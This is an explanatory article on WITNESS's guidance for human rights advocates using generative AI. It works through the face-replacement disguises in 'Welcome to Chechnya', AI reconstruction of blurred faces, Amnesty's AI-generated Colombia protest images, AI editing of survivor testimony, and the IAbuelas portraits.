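# WITNESS's guidance on using generative AI in human rights advocacy

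## What does WITNESS advise, and why did it take up the question?

WITNESS is an international human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuse. Founded in 1992, it provides training, writes guidance and advocates to technology companies and lawmakers. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026), by two members of its staff, lists typical subjects of the footage: the violent dispersal of a protest, the shelling of a residential building, the poisoning of a river by an oil spill. WITNESS says on its website that it aims to ensure that real evidence of violations "can't be ignored, discredited, or faked".

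In June 2023 WITNESS published advice on when human rights advocates may use AI to make or alter images, video and audio. They may use it to hide a person's identity, to illustrate testimony, to reconstruct a place that cameras cannot reach, and to make satire or art. When they do, they should take care over consent, tell the audience what they did, and avoid making work harder for other people who gather evidence. They should not generate scenes of an event when they can get real footage of it, and they should not leave AI to edit what survivors and witnesses said.

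Generative AI here means systems that produce new images, video, audio or text, usually from a written prompt or an example. Synthetic media are images, video or audio wholly or partly generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they didn't, or that puts one person's likeness on another. Informed consent is agreement from someone who understands how others will use their image, voice or story, and what the risks are.

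### From warning about deepfakes to using them

WITNESS was worried when it first took up the subject. On 11 June 2018, together with First Draft, a project of a Harvard research centre on media and politics, it gathered thirty technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss what the new tools might do to public trust, journalism and human rights documentation. At the time, "deepfake" still mostly meant the product of face-swapping software. WITNESS's account of the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), gives little space to positive uses, and its examples of them are dubbing, animation and virtual meetings, not advocacy. The organisers did note that "artists and provocateurs" were among those missing from the meeting.

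The meeting launched WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* programme, whose project page lists twelve recommendations. The first is to calm the rhetoric, because WITNESS believes that deepfakes extend old problems and that alarmed talk creates many of the harms people fear. Most of the others concern defence, such as fairer access to detection tools and the duties of platforms. Only the twelfth, which calls for ethical standards in political and civil society campaigning, covers how people should act if they use synthetic media for a good cause.

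Between 27 August and 8 October 2020, WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio, part of a documentary research lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held seven online talks called *Deepfakery*. The speakers included artists who had faked videos of powerful people, the Brazilian deepfake satirist Bruno Sartori, and reporters who covered the use of deepfakes against women, journalists and activists. Another speaker, David France, had used face replacement in his film "Welcome to Chechnya" to protect LGBTQ people fleeing persecution. The technique puts another person's face over a filmed person's face while keeping the original expressions.

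The harmful and protective uses are technically similar, since both put one face over another. *A summary of key insights from Deepfakery*, an article in Immerse, a magazine of the same MIT lab, reports that the firm Deeptrace looked at about 15,000 deepfake videos in 2019 and found that 96% were pornographic, with the faces of female celebrities mapped onto other bodies. The same article offers France's film as a possible model of ethical use. Samantha Cole, the journalist who first reported on deepfakes in 2017, told the series that the makers of the pornography had left out consent. If that is right, a human rights group gains little by being for or against the technique in general, and has to work out the conditions under which a use is acceptable.

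By June 2023, the question had moved up WITNESS's agenda. Its one-page summary of recommendations, *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes*, puts ethical standards for campaigning first among five broader measures. The new wording also names human rights campaigning alongside political and civil society campaigning. WITNESS was asking for rules that would bind human rights campaigners like itself, and it published its attempt at them the same month.

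### The guidance of June 2023

The 2023 guidance is a blog post, "Using Generative AI for Human Rights Advocacy", which anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) published on 28 June. Both worked on WITNESS's Technology Threats and Opportunities team. The International Documentary Association describes Raquel Vazquez Llorente as a lawyer and the team's head of law and policy. Her co-author, shirin anlen, who spells the name without capitals, has since written for WITNESS on AI detection and AI in documentary film. On 11 July they published an excerpt for campaigners, *AI can be a powerful tool for campaigners* (anlen and Vazquez Llorente, 2023).

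WITNESS could draw on two sources. Its team was experimenting with publicly available tools that make a picture from a written prompt, add or remove objects in a real photograph, transfer one person's likeness to another, or clone a voice. It had also been consulting human rights defenders, journalists and technologists on four continents since 2018, and people on the front line had repeatedly told it that others were attacking their footage and their credibility. The post includes no results from the experiments and no account of who took part in the consultations, so its recommendations are best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners. That is more or less how anlen and Vazquez Llorente present them. They call the advice their "current thinking", expect to revise it as the tools develop, ask for comments, and hope to help similar groups that are writing their own internal policies.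 They leave some questions open, including copyright and the privacy of people whose images end up in training data.

Four considerations apply to every use. The first is that an advocate's use of AI should not undermine the credibility, safety or content of other human rights organisations, journalists, fact-checkers and documentation groups. This protects people who are neither shown in the picture nor its intended audience. A large international organisation might publish a synthetic video with little harm to itself, but a small local group whose government already dismisses its footage as fake must then defend real recordings to a more suspicious public. For this reason, anlen and Vazquez Llorente ask global organisations in particular to think about the standards they set. This duty is awkward to carry out because the harm would fall on strangers, and probably later.

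The post's next recommendation is that anyone who publishes media that AI has generated or manipulated should always disclose it. Direct disclosure is a sign that the audience can see, hear or read, such as a caption or a visible watermark, and it has to be legible to the people who encounter the material. Indirect disclosure is a machine-readable sign, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, which helps others trace provenance, the record of how a piece of media was made and changed. anlen and Vazquez Llorente ask advocates only to consider indirect disclosure, since adding it with open-source tools took advanced technical knowledge in 2023. They also want direct disclosure to explain how the maker produced or altered the media and, ideally, why, so a bare "made with AI" in the corner of the frame would not be enough.

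WITNESS is more flexible about consent. It asks for "a careful approach" and accepts a few exceptions, which an advocate can identify by asking who the subjects are, what groups they belong to and what the content is for. For example, a satirist who mocks a head of government need not ask permission first, because the work is meant to challenge someone with power. For harder cases, WITNESS refers readers to existing guidelines on informed consent in visual media, and to good practice on footage of minors, people with mental disabilities, people under coercion and perpetrators of abuse. Including perpetrators matters because an advocate might otherwise assume that a torturer's likeness can be used for any purpose.

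The remaining consideration is what audiences expect of the genre. If a filmmaker uses AI to create a crowded prison cell for a fiction film about political prisoners, viewers already know that they are looking at sets and actors, and the invented cell can help them feel something about a difficult subject. If the same picture appears in a report that accuses a named prison of overcrowding, it will mislead readers, who will take it as a record of that prison because factual reporting carries an implicit promise of accuracy and realism. anlen and Vazquez Llorente add that expectations can shift over time, especially when someone reuses footage for a purpose its maker never intended. A still from the fiction film could circulate years later as apparent proof, so they advise disclosure and consent even where the original genre allowed invention.

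After these general points, WITNESS turns to three uses and lists questions for each, sixteen in all, that an organisation should ask itself before it publishes. They include whether someone could reverse the mask and reveal the real face, whether a person has checked the accuracy and tone of the result, and how easily someone could edit out the watermark. WITNESS does not score the answers or set a threshold at which a project fails. The table shows the verdict on each use.

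| Use | Examples | Verdict | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | Blurring, altered or cloned voices, face replacement | Acceptable with conditions | Consent; disclosure where the change is not obvious; respect for the person's dignity; close human oversight |
| Visualising testimony and reconstructing places | Pictures for an audio testimony; a destroyed or closed site; a likeness of a dead person | Acceptable with conditions, and with particular care for the dead | Disclosure; reconstructions that rest on verified information; consent of next of kin or community for the dead. **AI should not generate people and events where real footage exists and is obtainable. AI should not autonomously edit the words or change the tone of testimony.** |
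| Satire and artistic expression | Parody of a public figure | Worth protecting as free expression | Clear labelling; a check on consent if the work shows anyone other than a public figure |

Both prohibitions fall under the second use. anlen and Vazquez Llorente base the first on the risks people take to film real events, and the second on AI's tendency to introduce errors and change meaning. They also distinguish generating a whole event from altering a face, figure or voice. Without that distinction, the first prohibition would appear to rule out "Welcome to Chechnya", whose filmmakers altered real footage.

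### What WITNESS has added since

Two years later, WITNESS addressed the subject again for a wider audience in its *Submission to Call for Contributions* (2025), dated 1 May. It wrote the submission with the Co-Creation Studio and the Archival Producers Alliance, a group formed in 2023 out of concern about hyper-realistic AI imagery in documentaries. The submission went to the Advisory Committee of the UN Human Rights Council, which was preparing a study on AI and creativity. The committee had asked what artistic integrity means where AI is involved, and the three organisations answered by identifying four kinds of integrity.

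Integrity to truth means that creators should not generate synthetic versions of truthful original material that already exists, especially in documentary or evidentiary work. This is close to the first prohibition of 2023, but the submission applies it to artists and creators generally. Integrity to audiences means being open about how and why a creator used AI and which parts of the work are synthetic. The 2023 post includes a general duty of disclosure, but it mentions identifying the synthetic parts only as a question about reconstructions. Integrity to the creative community covers attribution, fair payment and copyright for the people whose work trained the tools. Here the submission takes a position on an issue that anlen and Vazquez Llorente had listed as unresolved.

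The largest change concerns integrity to subjects. The three organisations want consent to be clear, informed and revocable, with the usual exception for political satire. The 2023 guidance recommends informed consent but doesn't mention withdrawal. The right to withdraw matters a good deal in human rights work because the danger can change. Someone who agreed to appear while safe in exile may later have relatives under threat at home. It is less certain how much the right protects people in practice. An organisation can take down its own copy of a video and stop showing it, but WITNESS and its partners themselves observe that creators lose control over how others frame and share media once it spreads through closed social media groups. Withdrawing consent doesn't remove those copies, and an organisation that asks for revocable consent would have to explain this to be honest with its subjects.

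The newest project from the same circle of organisations is Reality Check, which WITNESS announced on 19 November 2026. Its partners are the MIT studio, the Archival Producers Alliance and the International Documentary Association. WITNESS and the studio already ran a monthly working group on AI and documentary, which the MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Fall 2025 Newsletter* (2025) invited readers to join. The partners in Reality Check plan to research together, share knowledge and act collectively to help documentary makers and visual journalists deal with AI. WITNESS's own reason for joining is that AI images can mislead, while people can also dismiss authentic footage as AI-made. The launch notice sets out aims but no new rules for advocates.

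No replacement for the 2023 text appears elsewhere in WITNESS's published work either. *Our Work on AI*, the overview on WITNESS's AI website, still lists the post among its reports and articles, and the 2025 submission links to it. The overview divides the organisation's strategy into four parts (shape, resist, adopt, reimagine), and advocates' own use of AI fits best under "adopt". Most of the recent output belongs to the first two. *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*, a list that runs to October 2026, is largely about labelling, provenance and the duties of platforms and governments. In February 2026, WITNESS urged the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions to recommend presuming that AI-made sexualised impersonation is non-consensual. That rule is stricter on consent than anything in the 2023 guidance, but it covers only what platforms should remove, so it doesn't change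 the advice on what campaigners may make.

In WITNESS's most recent statement of its thinking, from November 2026, Castellanos and Santos ask whether people need a "right to reality". They propose five things for it to protect: to know how content was made, to be believed, not to be impersonated, not to be deceived at scale, and to have a say in how the systems that establish authenticity are run. Several of these overlap with the 2023 considerations. Castellanos and Santos insist that no new framework should add to the burden of proof on those least able to bear it. They offer the idea for discussion, and WITNESS's next step is to study the gaps in existing human rights law.

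The blog post of June 2023 therefore remains WITNESS's fullest advice on what advocates may make with AI. WITNESS expected to revise it as the technology changed, and the technology has since changed a great deal. On its AI website, WITNESS calls the release of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, a major turning point for trust in what people see. Its advice to advocates on using such tools still consists of the three uses, two prohibitions and sixteen questions it published in 2023.

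## When may a witness's face or voice be replaced?

Witnesses who fear reprisals usually appear on screen as a blur or a silhouette, often with a distorted voice. This gives them some protection, but it hides the fear or grief on their faces, and viewers find it harder to care about someone they can't see. David France, the American journalist who directed "Welcome to Chechnya" (2020), told Coyle of the Associated Press that these methods were "dehumanizing". He believed the world had heard little about the persecution of gay people in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia, partly because the only testimony came from people behind a curtain.

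WITNESS's 2023 guidance allows AI disguises on certain conditions, and anlen and Vazquez Llorente give France's film as an example. The film's makers have described their work in unusual detail, so it is a good case for trying out WITNESS's questions.

### How "Welcome to Chechnya" hid its subjects

France followed a network of activists who were smuggling LGBTQ people out of Chechnya, where the authorities had been detaining, torturing and killing them since 2017. He promised the people he filmed that he would disguise them so well that their own mothers wouldn't recognise them. Relatives were sometimes a threat, and a young woman the film calls Anya expected her father, a Chechen official, to kill her. France admitted that he didn't yet know how he would keep the promise. His subjects gave him a conditional release and kept the final say until they had seen the result, as he explained in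 VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Truth About the LGBTQ Purge in Welcome to Chechnya* (2021).

France's first attempts failed. His team traced over people in the footage to make moving drawings, and when the drawings still looked like them, the team enlarged noses and altered the shapes of faces. France recalled in befores & afters' *How 'Welcome to Chechnya' used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021) that this made people easier to recognise, because it exaggerated the features their mothers knew best. Digital glasses and cartoon masks either hid too little or looked absurd next to accounts of torture. France then turned to face replacement and found a visual effects supervisor, Ryan Laney, who thought he could do it.

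Thomson's *Digital Disguise* gives the fullest account of the method. Twenty-two volunteers, most of them LGBTQ activists from New York and California, let their faces replace those of 22 subjects (later accounts put both numbers at 23). Filming took six days in a Brooklyn studio cut off from the internet. Each volunteer sat in front of a blue screen and a grid of nine cameras. The crew studied each clip from the finished edit and recreated its camera angle and lighting, such as the fluorescent glare of a burger restaurant or the dark of an aeroplane. The volunteers blinked, moved their eyes, and spoke a sentence that contained the sounds of Russian, so that the cameras recorded every mouth shape the film would need.

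Laney's tool adapts style transfer, a machine-learning technique that can redraw a photograph of a garden in the manner of a Van Gogh painting. Here the "style" was a volunteer's face. The model learned from pictures of the subject in the film and of the volunteer in the studio, and matched the shapes of their faces. It could then produce the volunteer's face with the subject's expression for each frame. Effects artists checked every frame for fit, colour and light. According to Kaufman, Laney limited them to technical corrections in *Welcome to Chechnya* on ethical grounds, so nobody could make a witness look sadder than they had been. The team treated more than 400 shots, over an hour of screen time.

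The replacement voices came from Russian-speaking volunteers in New York who re-recorded the lines, not from AI. France had first tried altering the original voices electronically, but the results sounded like machines.

France then took the finished scenes back to the subjects, who noticed identifying details that no outsider could have. A jacket had been a gift, and a piece of jewellery was a family heirloom. One man was recognisable by the shape of his head. The team changed all of these and often replaced the view from a window with a view of another country, to confuse anyone who might use the film to find people. Laney told MadeGood that everyone he covered saw the footage before release and was comfortable with it. France had also let each person choose whether to be disguised.

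The film opens with a title card: "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised." The disguised faces were more convincing than the team had expected, so the team added a soft, blurry edge around them and made the blur stronger in the first 20 or so shots. The post-production supervisor also cut some dialogue from those shots so that viewers would look at the faces instead of reading subtitles.

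In one scene, a man called Grisha attends a press conference, a woman hands him a microphone and calls him Maxim Lapunov, and the volunteer's face disguising him dissolves into his own. Lapunov had gone public before the effects work began, so the disguise served the storytelling more than his safety. France considered leaving him uncovered throughout, but covered him until that moment so that viewers would understand how much risk he was already taking.

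### The audience study

France worried that an almost-human face would repel viewers, an effect known as the uncanny valley. He took the options to Thalia Wheatley, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, whose graduate student Chris Welker ran a study with 109 students. The students watched four versions of a clip in a single session on a secure website, according to Dartmouth's *Thalia Wheatley's Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020). One version was unaltered, one replaced the whole face, one replaced the face except for the eyes, and one turned the subject into a cartoon. The students rated how alive and how eerie each version seemed, then compared the versions for emotional connection, according to The Dartmouth's *Professor Thalia Wheatley plays integral special effects role in new HBO documentary* (2020).

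Gramigna (2024), in *Preserving Anonymity*, reproduces the ratings for how unsettling each version was. Higher numbers are worse.

| Version | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face replaced | 33.2 | 28.22 |
| Unaltered face | 41.11 | 28.99 |
| Face replaced, own eyes kept | 48.72 | 26.51 |
| Cartoon | 49.39 | 28.85 |

All three disguises differed significantly from the unaltered face (p = 0.034 for the full replacement, 0.007 for the version with the real eyes and 0.017 for the cartoon). The researchers had expected the real eyes to help. Welker guesses that light fell differently on the eyes and the replacement face, and that viewers sensed the mismatch but couldn't identify it.

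The study gave France a good reason to choose full replacement over the version with real eyes. It gives much weaker support to the idea that face replacement moves people more than a blur does, because none of the four versions was a blur or a silhouette, which France had already ruled out on his own judgement. It's also unclear whether being less unsettling than the real face is an advantage. Laney attributes the difference to students worrying more about the person when they saw the real face, and human rights filmmakers presumably want viewers to feel some of that worry. The ratings varied widely relative to the eight-point gap, the viewers all came from one American college, and France and his producer were co-authors. Wheatley (2023) still listed the paper as a preprint three years later.

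### Seven questions for a disguise

anlen and Vazquez Llorente ask seven questions of anyone who plans to protect an identity with AI. For France's film, the answers are as follows.

1. Who are the subjects, and what groups do they belong to? They are LGBTQ people in flight from their government and sometimes from their families. The case for a disguise could hardly be stronger.
2. What is the intent of the content? France wanted to expose a crime whose victims could not safely appear.
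3. Have the people depicted or involved given informed consent? They agreed to the filming, and agreed again once they had seen themselves in disguise, which is better than a signature on a form before anyone knows what the disguise will look like. One doubt remains. Many of them were living in a shelter run by the activists who had let France in, and people who depend on their hosts may find it hard to refuse.
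4. If the change isn't obvious, does the audience know about it? For the faces, yes. The title card is less clear about the rest. A viewer who reads that people are "digitally disguised" might still take the voices for their own, and would have little reason to suspect that the city outside the window is in another country.
5. Could someone reverse the mask? Probably not from the face alone, but nobody can promise it.
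6. Does the result preserve the person's dignity? France rejected several disguises because they didn't. One subject told the team that watching the film helped him process what had happened, because it was like seeing it happen to someone else.
7. Does the result reinforce biases in the AI's training data? The risk looks low, since the model copied particular volunteers and did not invent a face from millions of pictures. Bias could still have entered through the casting. The team matched jawlines and build, but Chechen viewers would be better judges than a New York effects crew of whether the faces look right.

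### Can someone undo the mask?

A disguise has to last as long as the film circulates, and the tools for undoing it keep improving. How well it lasts depends on whether the filmmaker has obscured the original face or removed it.

Blurring a face degrades the information in the image without erasing it. Each point is replaced with an average of the points around it. Suppose four neighbouring points have brightness values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their average is 25, but many other sets of four numbers have the same average, so nobody can work out the originals from that average alone. A blurred face, however, consists of thousands of overlapping averages, and each one rules out some possible originals. A model trained on faces can rule out many more, because most arrangements of points don't look like a face.

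A full face replacement puts a volunteer's features where the subject's used to be in the published frame. It is harder to undo than a blur, because sharpening the picture can only make the volunteer's face clearer. But the technique preserves the subject's expressions by design, and Laney came to think that people convey feeling more through the motion of the face than through its shape. If someone has a distinctive way of moving their face, a faithful replacement will keep some of it, and a mother might notice. Posture, gait, clothing and background can also identify people, which is why the jacket and the windows mattered. The original footage was also a danger, so France's team kept it on encrypted drives and edited it on computers that had never been online.

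The 2023 guidance, which anlen co-wrote, lists blurring and pixelation among the ways to disguise someone. The evidence against blurring has since grown. For *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, anlen and Ivens (2026) ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercially available AI tools, which brought back facial structure and produced a plausible face. anlen and Ivens, who heads open source research at Human Rights Watch, conclude that "blurring, as we have known it, is over".

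This was an informal test on one photograph. Generative tools fill gaps with details typical of faces in general, so a plausible face may be wrong. anlen and Ivens don't claim that the result matched the children, but they argue that even an inaccurate face narrows the search, since it suggests age, gender and ethnicity. They also note that in January 2026, people online used AI to complete the partly covered face of a US immigration agent who had shot a woman dead. If a generated face is wrong, it can harm a stranger who happens to resemble it.

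Human Rights Watch had already changed its practice in 2024. Its crews now film people who need anonymity from behind, or film only their shadow, and keep landmarks out of the frame, so that no identifying picture exists. For existing footage, the experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted recommended covering anything that could identify someone with solid blocks of colour. This is the safest course, but it brings back France's original problem in a worse form, because even a blur leaves some sense that a human being is there, and a solid block removes it.

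The experts also suggested putting an AI-generated face over the real one and then blurring it, so that anyone who removed the blur would find only the generated face. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, the tool produced an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. They also ask how using generative AI to edit evidence would affect a human rights organisation's reputation.

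Judged only by the risk of reversal, full face replacement compares better with blurring now than it did in 2020. But France's version added nearly a year to post-production, according to MIT Open Documentary Lab's *David France* (2020). Laney has since offered the technique to others as a service, and Jennifer Ngo used it in "Faceless", a film about the Hong Kong protests. A local group that has to publish a video tonight doesn't have time for this, and is more likely to use a quick automatic tool like the one that aged the child.

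### What viewers, witnesses and volunteers stand to lose

People judge whether to believe someone partly by the face, so a borrowed one may mislead them even when every word is true. For Wheatley, whether this is a problem depends on what the film is about. Changing a man's jaw or eye colour would be a problem in a documentary about his looks, but this one is about what he went through, and "it's still his story". That seems right for the face, since the expressions are his. It's less convincing for the voice, because a viewer persuaded by a catch in the voice is responding to a volunteer in a recording studio.

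A further difficulty is that a face invented by AI might make testimony more persuasive than the witness's own face would have. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from photographs and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. But the generated portraits were of people who don't exist, and the finding may not carry over to a moving face with a visible edge around it.

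"Another Body", a 2023 documentary by Sophie Compton and Reuben Hamlyn, follows an American student who discovers deepfake pornography of herself, and hides her behind a face made with the same kind of technology. At a panel on deepfakes in documentary that NAB Amplify summarised, Compton said there was power in reclaiming the technology. Hamlyn favours telling audiences about it, but said a complicated disclosure can disrupt the emotion of a film. The abusers and the filmmakers both replaced a face, but only the filmmakers had the student's agreement. Laney similarly calls a video a deepfake when the person under the mask, the person who supplies the face or the audience doesn't know about it or hasn't agreed to it.

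AI can also distort the witness, and anlen and Vazquez Llorente warn that it can deform bodies or exaggerate racial and gender stereotypes. Even in Laney's careful process, the model sometimes turned the grain in dark, grainy shots into tiny facial movements that the witness had not made. His team caught these errors by looking at every frame. Checking matters more when the face comes from a written prompt, as it may with the AI avatars that participants in an African workshop suggested for whistleblowers (WITNESS, 2023). If an avatar copies no one's expressions, there may be no original performance to check it against.

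Consent is hardest to repair after a film is released. WITNESS and its partners have called since 2025 for consent that people can withdraw, but nobody can recall a film that has aired on HBO. France gave his subjects a veto at the last point when it could still work. A disguise also makes it easier for witnesses to change their minds later. Lapunov was able to reveal his identity after being disguised, but a witness who has already shown their face can't become anonymous again. Vazquez Llorente told the panel that organisations may need to disguise people years later, when they reuse old footage for a purpose its subjects never considered. Disguising people in the new version doesn't change the old one, however.

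The volunteers can't withdraw either. France said that they had lent their faces "as human shields", and anyone who mistakes the disguise for a witness's real face will be looking for a volunteer. The volunteers at least knew what they were agreeing to. Generated faces would make volunteers unnecessary, but anlen and Ivens point out that an invented face may still resemble a real person, who has not consented.

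## When may AI depict victims, the dead or events that no one filmed?

France's team had footage of its subjects and only had to cover their faces. Advocates often have less to work with, such as a recording of a former prisoner describing a cell, the ruins of a village, or a few photographs of someone who has died. The 2023 guidance allows AI-generated images in all three situations, with stricter conditions the more closely an image depicts a real person.

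### Testimony and places without pictures

When testimony exists only as sound or text, advocates may use AI to illustrate it, much as documentary makers have long used animation. anlen and Vazquez Llorente want such pictures to convey the emotions and subtext of an experience. They ask advocates to state clearly that the result is an artistic expression and doesn't follow the testimony word for word. That is easier to make clear if the pictures don't look like photographs. Suppose a woman describes the night soldiers took her brother. A loosely drawn figure in a doorway conveys her fear. A photorealistic soldier also has a uniform, a weapon and a face, and viewers can't tell which of these details the software added.

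A drawback of an obviously artificial style is that it now looks generic. In *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, anlen and Cizek (2026) complain that AI dream sequences always end up as the same "vaguely ethereal AI slop". A human illustrator may serve the witness better.

Reconstructing a place makes a stronger claim, because the picture is supposed to show what a real place was like. WITNESS allows it for sites that have been destroyed or closed to cameras, such as a prison, if the reconstruction is based on verified information and the maker explains how they produced it. The guiding questions cover what information is available, how much accuracy viewers will expect, whether a person has checked the result, and whether the maker can show the gaps between the facts and the picture. The last question matters most with AI, because an image generator normally fills the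 whole frame, including areas a draughtsman could leave blank for lack of information, and the invented parts look as real as the documented ones.

A reconstruction by Amnesty International and SITU Research, a visual investigations group, shows how much work verification can involve. On 3 May 2021, Colombian security forces attacked a vigil at a roundabout in Siloé, a neighbourhood of Cali, and three young people died of gunshot wounds. According to Amnesty's *Colombia* (2022), the investigators analysed more than 200 pieces of audiovisual material, interviewed witnesses and matched each account to a time and place. They concluded that the police had faced no imminent threat that could justify lethal weapons. If someone disputes where an officer stood, the investigators can go back to a particular video. Amnesty doesn't mention generative AI in its account of the method, but the same standard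 applies to AI-generated reconstructions.

David France and Jesse Short Bull used AI-assisted recreations in their film "Free Leonard Peltier" for moments with no archival footage. Starling Lab's *After the Rubicon* (2026) reports that they consulted archive professionals and told audiences what they had done.

Documentary makers have stricter guidelines than WITNESS for recording how AI was used. The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) recommends a cue sheet for every AI element, listing the prompt, the software version, the date, any reference material and where the element appears in the film. A human rights group could use such a sheet to show an official where a detail came from. The Alliance also warns against turning a photograph into a moving image without telling viewers, since they may think someone filmed the scene. The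 same technique appears, without a warning, in anlen and Vazquez Llorente's list of ways to reconstruct a place.

### When real footage exists

The first thing WITNESS prohibits is generating people and events when real footage exists and advocates can obtain it. In support, anlen and Vazquez Llorente point out that people take risks to film abuses and that audiences expect real information about real events.

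Two months before WITNESS published this guidance, Amnesty had shown why a rule might be needed. At the end of April 2023, its Norwegian account posted three AI-generated images to mark the second anniversary of Colombia's National Strike, the same protests as in the Siloé case. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in a Colombian flag. The flag's stripes were in the wrong order, and the officers' names were gibberish. A small note in the corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

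Amnesty defended the images at first. It told Gizmodo that real photographs would have exposed protesters to reprisals, that it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia, and that many of the abuses happened in the dark after security forces cut the electricity. In a statement printed in VICE's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), it said it had used vivid colours and left in the imperfections so that nobody would mistake the pictures for photographs.

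Sam Gregory, then WITNESS's executive director, wrote on Twitter that there would be ways to use AI imagery for advocacy but "this is not it". He told Gizmodo that Amnesty could have protected people by other means, and that large organisations set precedents that smaller groups have to live with. Amnesty took the images down. Its Americas director, Erika Guevara Rosas, who had presented the Siloé reconstruction a year earlier, told The Guardian that Amnesty didn't want the criticism "to distract from the core message in support of the victims". Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* quotes the statement, in which she also said that Amnesty took the criticism seriously but didn't say that the images had been a mistake.

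The guidance repeats Gregory's point about precedents almost word for word but doesn't name Amnesty, so we can only infer how the prohibition applies to these images. Footage certainly existed. VICE noted that there were thousands of photographs of the protests and that Amnesty had worked with photojournalists who were there. Amnesty replied, in effect, that it could obtain the photographs but couldn't safely publish them, a situation the wording of the rule doesn't cover. WITNESS seems to accept Amnesty's reasoning in principle. In its 2025 submission to the UN committee, it describes helping communities to experiment with AI visuals "especially where real visuals are too dangerous to share".

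Even so, danger is a weak excuse for using AI images. Amnesty could have disguised the faces in real photographs. It could also have relied on Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who lost an eye in the protests and later sought asylum in Norway. She had already agreed to an interview, and Amnesty posted it among the AI images.

One of the images is harder to judge because it is unclear what counts as the "event". The text over it said that police had raped and insulted women and LGBTI people who took part in the protests. There is plenty of footage of the National Strike, but probably none of a particular rape, and no decent organisation would publish it if there were. If the event is a particular rape, Amnesty could have illustrated a survivor's account under the rules for testimony. But the picture showed an invented woman in front of invented flames, and Amnesty didn't present it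 as any particular person's account.

WITNESS doesn't say whether footage counts as obtainable when a group can't afford the licence. WITNESS and its partners warn in their joint submission that cheap synthetic images may displace archive material as documentary budgets shrink, and they ask for funding to counter this. If cost were an accepted excuse, the prohibition would offer little protection in human rights work, where money is usually short.

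The Archival Producers Alliance is less strict on this point. It asks filmmakers who simulate a real person to consider whether they have made a reasonable search for genuine material showing that person at that place and time, but it doesn't forbid them to use AI if they find some. By 2025 the Alliance had moved closer to WITNESS's position, since the two organizations' joint submission asks artists to avoid using AI in that case.

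### Who may edit a survivor's words?

WITNESS's other prohibition is on letting AI autonomously edit the words of survivors, victims and witnesses, or change their tone. In the version for campaigners, anlen and Vazquez Llorente say AI should not do this "on its own", because it can introduce errors and shifts of meaning, and because testimony calls for a sensitivity and comprehension that they consider beyond AI's capabilities. Neither wording rules out an editor asking AI to suggest cuts and then checking each one.

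The second reason was fair in June 2023, but it is out of date as a general statement about AI. The leading models of late 2026 can follow hours of interviews, explain what a hesitation might imply, and notice when a proposed cut would turn a suspicion into an accusation. They may be less reliable with a witness who speaks a language or dialect that is scarce in the training data, which WITNESS and its partners describe as mostly Western and English. That is a reason to test a model on the language before using it, and a human editor who doesn't speak it well would need the same check.

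The worry about errors has held up better, and in one way it has grown, because a fluent model's mistakes are harder to spot than those of clumsier software. If a model changes "they took him" to "soldiers abducted him", the new sentence reads better than the old one, and an editor may not notice that the witness never said who "they" were.

Another argument for the rule doesn't depend on how good the models are. Testimony has authority because a particular person chose to say it in a particular way. A survivor may call an assault "the accident" for years, and an edit that makes this clearer takes away their choice of words. They agreed to share their own account, and someone has to answer to them for every change. The Archival Producers Alliance writes that AI material has "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship". The phrase refers to synthetic pictures and sound, but it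 also fits an unsupervised edit. A human editor can explain a cut, phone the witness and restore what was removed.

This argument would change the rule, though, because it applies to a human editor who tidies testimony without asking but not to an AI edit that the witness has heard and approved. The new rule would require the witness's approval and a record of changes, whether a person or an AI made them. It would also have to cover selection, since choosing four minutes from a four-hour interview can change its meaning without altering a word. Filmmakers now use AI for this kind of work, and *The Synthesis*, the column anlen writes with Cizek in Documentary Magazine, has asked what AI editing tools might lead them to overlook.

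### Portraits of Argentina's stolen children

The military dictatorship that took power in Argentina in 1976 killed or disappeared about 30,000 people. Around 500 children were taken from their parents or born in captivity, and many grew up in families close to the armed forces without knowing their real identities. The Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo (Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo) have searched for them since 1977 and had identified 133 by September 2023.

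That year Santiago Barros, an artist whose family had suffered under the dictatorship, began posting portraits of the missing children as adults on an Instagram account called IAbuelas ("IA" is Spanish for AI). He took photographs of each couple from the Abuelas' public online archive and combined them in Midjourney, an image generator. KTVZ reported that the app offered two male and two female faces, and Barros chose the most realistic-looking one of each sex. He published them with the parents' names and an estimated date of birth. He wanted to "stir the conscience" of people over 46 who had doubts about their origins.

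WITNESS discussed the project at a workshop in Bogotá in August 2023. It then wrote a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition with a voluntary framework for synthetic media. WITNESS's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* identifies three groups whose consent was at issue: the Abuelas, whose archive Barros used; the parents, whose faces he combined; and the children. Citing press reports, WITNESS says Barros didn't get consent from the Abuelas or any relatives before he started the project or published it. The parents were dead or missing, and nobody could ask the children because nobody knew who they were.

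Accounts of the labelling differ. WITNESS found no clear disclosure in the images and says that only two hashtags on Instagram, "#ia" and "#midjourney", indicated their origin. According to PetaPixel's *AI Used to Create Faces of Missing Children* (2023), Barros said in each post that this was an "unofficial artistic project" and that the results contained inaccuracies. Both accounts may be right, since Barros could have acknowledged inaccuracies without saying that AI made the faces. Either way, the warning was outside the picture, so copying the portrait alone would omit it.

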